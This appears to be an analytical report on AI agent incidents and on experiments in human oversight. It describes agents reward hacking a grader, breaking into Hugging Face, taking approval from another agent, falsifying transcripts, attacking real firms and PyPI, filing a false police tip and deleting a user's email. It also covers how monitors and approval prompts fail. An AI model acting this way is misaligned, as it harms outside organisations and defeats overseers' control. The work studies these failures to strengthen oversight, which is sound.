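Cheating of this sort is called reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. OpenAI found that it had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. Some of the cheating worked, and the training then rewarded it. The test also gave the agents a strong incentive to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

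The agents gained nothing by breaking into Hugging Face. Days before they stopped attacking it, many of them already had an answer that would have earned full marks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the answer, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not do.

Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and roughly 700 joined the attack. METR found that most were looking for information about the grader so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions to steal. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.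 They joined anyway, mainly because it seemed useful to the group's cheating and because they tended to help agents that asked.

An agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems when it paused, writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, writing that "GO authorization" had arrived. The first agent had stopped and waited for approval, as keeping a human in the loop requires, but it accepted that approval from another agent rather than a person. Some agents refused to take part, including one that described the attack as "clearly unethical".

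METR also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) showed a false result for some command. All the examples METR saw were small, obvious tests. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents' target was the automatic grader and that they rarely seemed to be aiming at humans. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two are describing different logs or different periods. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who relies on reviewing an agent's actions afterwards.

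The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the scope, which left out the safeguards, the company's response and almost everything outside 7–13 July, and could remove non-public information from the text. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. It also says it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model lied to protect other agents, but is not confident it would have noticed.

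### Anthropic's incidents and the search for them

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. In these exercises, which an outside partner had built, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target's computer. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, so they could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

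Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model got into several outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

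Anthropic had found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access. In August, it discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts. These contained another incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. Anthropic reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

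Reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work. AI companies run agents at such a scale that machines already review the agents' work afterwards, and people check a sample of it.

In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. In September, it withdrew much of that explanation and named two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

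In an experiment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped attacking only when the proof was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run, without the history, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could understand the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task changed how it interpreted it. By contrast, Opus 4.7, which had recognised that the company was real, attacked much less often once the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

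Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Before acting harmfully, the newer models always stated that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true. The 30% rate therefore may not predict how they would act on the real internet.

Neither company has shown exactly where in training the behaviour came from, but they suspect similar causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, that model broke out of its environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models did not go nearly as far. OpenAI's evidence is that cheating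 rose during training in a model that later misbehaved. Anthropic's evidence is stronger because its researchers changed the training and observed the result, though another language model simulated all the systems under attack.

The same post reports that automatic monitors had flagged some flawed training exercises, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI's on-call staff made much the same error on 27 June.

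On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes further, mostly minor, actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The tip ended up in spam, so it probably had little effect on the police. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but still suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

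### When the check falls to someone else

The police had not agreed to supervise Claude, but only their spam folder kept the false tip from reaching a detective. When an AI agent exceeds its instructions, the effects often reach people like these, who have no authority over the agent and may not know it exists.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported such a case on 4 August. It was running a hacking test on Claude Mythos 5 and had deliberately given the model internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions and pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code. Maintainers decide which changes from strangers enter a project. Because the model was trying to persuade the maintainer, this check depended on the maintainer being sceptical as well as attentive.

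The moderator of a German wiki faced thousands of edits by AI agents. Checking 3,000 edits at a minute each takes 50 hours. In Turan's model of a tired reviewer, the operator can send fewer requests, but a wiki moderator cannot control how fast other people's agents write.

Even an agent's own user can struggle to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X what happened when she let OpenClaw, the agent from the Cline case, work on her email. She had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's prompt to make room, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it.

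Her approval rule was only a sentence in the prompt. If the harness had blocked every deletion until she clicked a button, the agent could not have deleted anything without her approval, whatever remained in its prompt. Her order to stop had the same weakness, because it was just another message for the model to process.

### Who noticed, and what worked

| Case | Who noticed first | Time until it ended | What ended it |
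|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's detection system | About 2 days | Hugging Face cut off access |
| The same agents at OpenAI | An internal team, in May | 12 days from 8 July, 55 from 26 May | Staff stopped the tests and blocked the network |
| Claude in hacking exercises | Anthropic, scanning transcripts afterwards | 10 to 34 hours of work per run | In one case the model stopped; Anthropic learned of all four later |
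| False police tip | Anthropic, about 2 months later | A single action | Nothing; the tip went to spam |
| OpenClaw inbox | The user, while it was happening | Until she reached the computer | She stopped it at the machine |

Hugging Face reacted much faster than OpenAI, even though OpenAI ran the agents and had seen far more of what they were doing. This was probably because any unauthorized access to Hugging Face's servers was clearly an attack, whereas OpenAI's staff had told the agents to hack and had to judge whether they had gone too far.

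OpenAI now uses monitors that read its agents' reasoning and actions and page staff about the most serious cases. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have had to pause it unless they found a reason to let it continue. This will waste some test runs, but that is much less harmful than a break-in at another company. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown with no person involved.

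OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring by studying this incident, so detecting it in hindsight is only weak evidence that the monitoring would detect the next one. A page also doesn't help if the person who receives it decides that nothing is wrong.

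Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can also repeat the agent's mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its three main incidents, and they missed the worst one because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled them too. A human reading the same reasoning could easily make the same mistake. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

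None of the checks that worked needed the agent to cooperate, which is in line with Carey's advice on shutdowns. Hugging Face revoked access, OpenAI's responders blocked the test and its network connections, and Yue went to the machine.

None of these cases properly tested whether human approval before each action would have helped. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were not allowed on the internet at all, so a reviewer could have refused every request to connect without needing to understand it. But OpenAI already had a fixed block that refused every request, and the agents got round it. They might have got round an approval prompt as well, unless it ran somewhere they could not reach.

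### Tests with the safeguards off

OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that their models were running without the normal safeguards. Testers switch off the classifiers that block hacking because they want to measure the most a model can do, and the test would fail if the model refused to take part. OpenAI's agents also lacked the standing instructions and machine reviewers that its commercial products use. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. OpenAI's machine reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs on which it was tried. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three of its main incidents.

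The unusual conditions behind these incidents make them a poor forecast of how ordinary products will behave. Asking an assistant to book a flight is very different from giving a hacking agent, with its refusals disabled, several days to work on an impossible task. The 80% figure for Mythos 5 comes from a scenario built to resemble a test that had already gone wrong.

Letting a model hack freely inside a test does not excuse a lack of supervision, because the company can still watch the edges of the test closely. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, and it ran them on many training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Containment matters most in these runs because developers switch off refusals to find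 out whether a model is dangerous. The organisations that suffered the break-ins had no say in how the tests were run.

Some of the activity in the Hugging Face incident came from a model already on public sale, not an unreleased prototype. METR estimates that this model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of it. A hundredfold reduction also offers less protection when there are many agents. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest.

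Some of the remedies are easy to implement. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that a task can be solved before they set it, and to write boundaries as instructions. They should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than that it has no access. Every prompt in Anthropic's four incidents included the false statement that the model had no internet access. A model that found itself online could then treat the internet as part of the exercise, whereas an instruction to stay off it would have applied whether or not the connection was real.

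The companies' explanation does not cover what happened to Yue's inbox. She was using the agent for ordinary office work with real email, and had told it to ask before acting.

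## Experiments on how well people supervise AI agents

A prompt before every deletion would have saved Summer Yue's email only if she had read the prompts and refused the bad deletions. In the off-switch game, the value of review depends on the share m of bad actions that the reviewer lets through and the share f of good actions that the reviewer blocks. Several research teams have measured these shares by giving people an agent to supervise and making it go wrong.

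Long before AI agents existed, psychologists were studying automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output and check it too little. It produces errors of commission, in which people act on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not point it out. The Patriot operator who accepted the machine's identification of a British jet made an error of commission. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevented it. Parasuraman and Manzey also describe complacency, in which people who are busy with other work stop monitoring the automated part. Simple practice does not cure it. Most people who hand a job to an agent do so to free themselves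 for other work, so they will usually supervise it under these conditions.

### How often people notice a hijacked agent

The largest of the recent experiments, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), had 303 participants from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. About half used language models every day, and 39% had technical jobs. Each person spent about 40 minutes on three of nine tasks, with an AI agent to help. The tasks looked like ordinary office work or errands, but the researchers had secretly compromised the agent in all of them.

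In one task, hidden text in a CV raised a candidate's ranking. In another, a doctored questionnaire led a medical agent to report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed. An AI travel agent added $10 to one company's fares because an attacker had written that instruction into the description of a rival's booking tool. An email agent collected personal information from the inbox, sent it to the attacker, then deleted the attacker's message and its own reply.

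Participants later answered whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. The researchers counted anyone who said "yes" or "unsure" as having perceived the attack. With the weakest of three warnings, the perception rate was 8.6%. To identify an attack, a participant also had to describe how it worked, and only 2.7% did. In one task, for example, hidden text in a job advertisement made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University" in a cover letter. A participant who noticed the odd spelling but took it for a mistake would have perceived the attack without identifying it.

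As a measure of the catch rate an operator needs, 2.7% is too strict, because a user can refuse to send a letter with a strange word in it without knowing how the word got there. The 8.6% is too generous in one respect, because it includes people who were unsure and said so only when asked. Every task contained an attack, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have said the same about an agent that was not under attack. The percentages also appear to be shares of attacks, not of people, since Li and colleagues count 85 participants (28%) who perceived an attack, and each participant faced three attacks.

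Some of the attacks left little to see. The email agent had deleted the evidence, and the surest way to catch the inflated fare was to check the fare elsewhere. The low detection rates therefore partly reflect how well the researchers hid their attacks, though a real attacker would hide them too.

Before the tasks, 75% of participants said they were confident they could spot problems in an AI system's output. These participants noticed attacks no more often than the others (8.0% against 8.9%). Many participants checked the agent's work, but one described looking at the first few results and trusting the rest once those matched.

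A supervisor can fail by not looking at the evidence, by looking at it without understanding it, or by noticing the problem and letting it through anyway. These failures are worth separating because a fix for one may not fix the others.

### Not looking

Only 24% of the participants who got the weakest warning, a disclaimer at the start of the session, noticed it. Those who missed it said they had been concentrating on the task.

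Watching an agent can narrow attention further. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, page designs that manipulate visitors, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves on imitation shopping, social media and video sites. They also watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing eight other tasks, and could pause or skip a recording if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

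Averaged over the 16 dark patterns, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when overseeing Operator. The largest gain was on default settings that worked against the user, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their own figures avoidance was higher with oversight in ten, tied at 100% in four and lower in two. Each figure comes from only about 11 people.

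The supervisors may not have produced much of the gain. Operator had already done all 16 tasks by itself, avoiding the manipulation in 11 and stopping to ask for confirmation in the other five. The supervisors did worst on those five, with avoidance rates between 25% and 82%, compared with at least 90% on every other task. People working alone had also done worst on those five, so those tasks were probably just the hardest. Still, Operator asked for help on the right tasks, and people often gave it the wrong answer.

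People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when they supervised an agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several supervisors looked only at the product the agent picked. The display showed the agent's plan beside its live actions, and eight people said they switched between the two and often missed something. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices. Supervisors often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This rule is crude, but supervisors can follow it without understanding the manipulation.

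People also choose not to review what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to the mishap in 80 of them. Some users had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, including some of the same 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but permits whatever code is inside the file, and even a careful user can't tell from the prompt what that code does.

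### Looking without understanding

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's work more closely than anyone else has. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each worked with a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not catch. The participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

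One task was to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Testing the code with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, since the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers' stage-by-stage counts show where the 43 misses happened:

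| What the participant did | Missed faults |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

People simply failed to look in only the six cases in the top row. In 33 of the 43, they did extra checks that either could not have exposed the fault or exposed it without their realising. A manager who counted tests and messages would have thought these reviewers were diligent.

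Participants wore smart glasses that recorded where they looked and a watch that measured heart rate and breathing, but none of these signals reliably separated the faults people fixed from those they missed. Among the 16 participants who fixed one fault and missed another, the main gaze measure even reversed direction. Time was a better guide, as people spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, and they typed for a smaller share of that time. But fixing a fault takes time, so the extra minutes may partly be a result of success rather than its cause.

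Skill helped in this experiment. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. In Li and colleagues' study, by contrast, technical professionals perceived fewer attacks than other participants under all three warnings (6.8% against 9.6% under the weakest). When a coding agent recommended a malicious software package, the professionals perceived none of the attacks, while the others perceived 8.1%.

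Li and colleagues suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's work and assume the agent produced it honestly, which would reconcile the two experiments. Knowing Python helps a reviewer see that a function ignores refunds, but it helps much less with working out that the agent took its advice from a document an attacker planted. But the gap between professionals and others was only about three or four percentage points under each warning, and the paper gives no significance test for it. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise did not protect people than that it made them worse.

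Giving reviewers more to read does not by itself ensure that they catch an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in step-by-step records of an agent's actions. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

### Noticing without acting

Plain language should remove most of the difficulty of understanding an approval prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested prompts that described each action in a few ordinary words. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly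 about the trip or reading the user's private messages. No attacker was involved.

One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model checked each action first and either allowed it or passed it to the person. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

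| | Approval of each action | Machine reviewer, then person | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The rules did worst because most of them left the decision to the participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions to participants as prompts, and participants approved 133. The "allow" rules let another 15 through automatically, so participants had personally approved most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

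It is less clear why this group approved 67% of the overreach it was asked about, when the group that saw every action approved 40%. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the more permissive people were left to answer them. This cannot explain the overall result, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who have written rules feel that they have already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data are not enough to test this. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap between the rules and approval of each action is statistically reliable.

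The machine reviewer did better than its column suggests. It could not refuse actions, but it passed all seven overreach actions to a person, along with three of the 11 actions that the tasks required. People then approved 46% of the overreach. If the system had refused everything the reviewer passed on, it would have blocked all the overreach, but also those three required actions. Eighteen scripted actions are far too few to judge a machine reviewer by, but in this experiment it caught more of the overreach than people did.

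Some of these approvals may not have been failures. Users can change their minds about travel insurance, and an action that a user has knowingly approved is arguably no longer overreach. This argument has some force for the most popular item, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of the people who saw every action approved. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach instead of 60%. The argument is weaker for example actions that participants had said, before the simulated day, an assistant should never take. The rules group later saw 56 of these as prompts and approved 24. They may have reconsidered, or they may have just said yes. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

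Li and colleagues also describe a gap between awareness and action, but their evidence for it is weaker. Participants rated the attack on the medical agent as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of those attacks. But in the paper's sample question, participants learn of the attack before they rate it, so those who rated it as serious may not have had the danger in mind while they worked.

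Even a person who reviews an agent's request, understands it and refuses it may block only one way of doing the task. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests from an agent, which then continued with another approach. The practitioner could no longer tell whether the agent was staying within the limit.

### Warnings and screens that improved detection

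Li and colleagues compared the disclaimer at the start with two stronger warnings: a small reminder beside every answer, and an alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious. Participants had to acknowledge the alert before continuing. Perception rose from 8.6% to 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. The alert also raised correct identification from 2.7% to 17.2%.

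The alert worked best where the suspicion was easy to check. It raised perception from 6% to 40% in the cover letter task and from 10% to 50% in a web search task. For the travel and email agents, where people had to compare fares or go through messages to check, perception reached only 15%. An alert can make people look at what an agent is doing, but they may still not understand what they see.

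To show an alert of this kind, a product would have to detect the suspicious output itself, and an operator with a reliable detector could simply block that output. People who saw warnings but still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system. The size of the benefit is also a little uncertain, since the paper describes three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another.

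Another approach is to put better information on the approval screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case that an ordinary approval prompt cannot handle. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, so a careful reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

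The researchers split 80 volunteers evenly among four versions of the screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The next added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fullest screen contained the same facts as the log but picked out the steps that mattered and stated the consequence in a sentence, in this case that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer still had to decide whether that broke the restriction.

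The table puts both experiments together, with each design compared to the simplest version in the same experiment:

| Design | What the researchers measured | Simplest version | This design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder beside every answer | Attacks perceived | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupts the task | Attacks perceived | 8.6% | 25.0% |
| Alert that interrupts the task | Attacks identified | 2.7% | 17.2% |
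| Exact details of the action | Unsafe requests refused | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Details, restriction and full log | Unsafe requests refused | 45.0% | 67.5% |
| The same facts with the consequence stated | Unsafe requests refused | 45.0% | 75.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Stating the consequence added about eight points, but the plausible range runs from a loss of four points to a gain of 20, so it may have had no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest screens. Decisions also took longer with the better screens, with a median of 39 seconds for the log and 33 for the stated consequence, compared with 16 for the simplest screen.

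Reviewers who saw more also refused slightly more legitimate requests, 14% with the fullest screen against 8% with the simplest. These results can be used in the payment example from the off-switch game, in which one payment in five is bad and the gain from review is 6(1 − m) − 8f. The simplest screen, with m = 0.55 and f = 0.08, gives a gain of about 2.1. The fullest, with m = 0.24 and f = 0.14, gives about 3.4 out of a possible 6, before subtracting the cost of the reviewer's time. On these numbers, even the simplest screen is better than no review, and the fullest is considerably better than the simplest.

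The software that writes the consequence statement can also block actions without a person watching. Hossain and colleagues tested this on two small open models, with 120 attacked runs for each. Blocking reduced the unsafe actions that went through from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, and each model finished four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The cases differed from those in the user study, so these rates do not show that the software works better than a person. The software also needs a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing, it caught 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, compared with 86% when the record was complete.

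Blocking keeps the worst requests away from the reviewer, and there is other evidence that this is easier than improving the reviewer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct those actions.

### Simulated stakes, short sessions and frequent attacks

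Participants in these experiments had nothing to lose. Someone who buys a pretend lounge pass with pretend money may be more careful with a real bank account, and one of the programmers said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not deserve more effort. The lack of real stakes probably made participants worse supervisors than they would be in practice.

In other respects the experiments probably make people seem better at supervising agents than they are. Bad actions were extremely common. They made up half of all requests in the study of approval screens and seven of 18 in Yan's simulated day, and every task that Li and colleagues set included one. If only one payment in 100 were bad, and reviewers refused the same shares of good and bad payments as in the study by Hossain and colleagues, review would be a net loss with any of the four screens because so many good payments would be refused.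 People who rarely see a bad request would presumably refuse fewer good ones, but they would also have less reason to look closely.

Dissanayake and colleagues found weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks.

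None of the participants had been trained to supervise AI agents, and it is uncertain how much training would help. The programmers found 28% of the hidden faults in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. This improvement is encouraging, though they had also learned to expect a trap. Over 90% of the people who perceived an attack under either of the stronger warnings told Li and colleagues that they would be more cautious in future, but they were only stating an intention. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training did not prevent automation bias, which is a reason to expect less from it.

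The sessions were also short. Yan's took about 11 minutes and the others mostly between 20 minutes and an hour, so they can reveal little about fatigue over weeks of use. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had to assume how a tired reviewer's attention declines, and none of these experiments measures that decline. The closest evidence comes from a study of real work, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have grown careless, or the agents' code may have improved. Their later reviews also took longer, which doesn't fit simple carelessness, but a growing backlog could explain the delay.

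## Approval records from AI products in use

Laboratory sessions end within about an hour, but a company that runs an agent as a product can see what its users approve over months. Anthropic has published the most detailed record of this kind. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

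### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the August figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show that. Suppose 1,000 prompts include ten dangerous commands. A perfect reviewer approves the other 990, or 99%. A user who refuses 30 prompts at random approves 97% and will usually stop none of the ten.

Most actions seem to be harmless. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. It judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and many of those were presumably intended. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI model that reviews requests in OpenAI's Codex also approves nearly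 all of them, about 99%, even though it doesn't get bored.

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual actions, so they do push back when a decision interests them. But they rarely reject a plan for safety reasons. The button for rejecting one reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user ask for changes, so someone who merely prefers a different design will press it. We can't infer from the 39% whether the same person would recognise a dangerous command.

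Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. By the summer of 2026, 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Those sessions produce hardly any prompts, so the 97% figure mostly describes people who had kept the checks on. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of surveyed software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, but such confidence predicted nothing in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

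Experienced users approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, about twice the rate of newer users. They also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift towards active monitoring, which would put a human on the loop. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most of this looks like steering the work, and any safety benefit seems incidental.

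### One dangerous command per session

To find out what people do with a dangerous prompt, Anthropic planted one in a coding study. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and describes them as professional testers, but gives no details of their programming experience. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, since only the text was different.

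Testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's machine reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The remaining 110 commands got past both.

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands let through, per 1,000 |
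|---|---|
| Tester, early in a session | about 830 |
| Tester, average | 864 |
| Tester, after 50 or more prompts | about 950 |
| Machine reviewer | 110 |
| Machine reviewer, then a tester for whatever it allows | 104 |

The bottom row assumes that testers would have made the same decisions after a machine check. On that assumption, they would have stopped only 6 of the 116 commands the machine missed, compared with about 16 at their usual catch rate. The commands the machine missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use people as a backstop.

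These results give a value for the miss rate m. In the payment example from the off-switch game, where a review costs 0.3, review by the average tester is worthwhile only if more than about 1 payment in 14 is bad. After 50 prompts, that threshold rises to 1 in 5. For the machine, the threshold is about 1 in 90, even if its reviews cost as much as a person's.

The decline from 17% to 5% is a rare measurement of something *Oversight Has a Capacity* had to assume. Even early in a session, these testers were below the 20% floor that Turan gave his imaginary reviewer. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain what determined when the command appeared. If careless testers got through more prompts, part of the drop reflects their carelessness rather than fatigue.

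The testers also had less to lose than someone working on their own computer. But dangerous commands were rare in this test, as they are in real work. That may be why the testers did so much worse than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who saw requests that were unsafe half the time.

Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with machine review. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, another AI model graded the harm, and nobody can work out the harm per session without knowing how many sessions of each kind were flagged.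 Some users on manual approval had also set rules that let whole classes of command run without a prompt, so part of the 6.3% may come from actions that no person saw.

### How the machine reviewer works

Anthropic calls the arrangement auto mode, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers. The first scans what the agent is about to read, such as a web page, and attaches a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The second, the reviewer itself, checks actions before they happen, except harmless ones such as reading a file.

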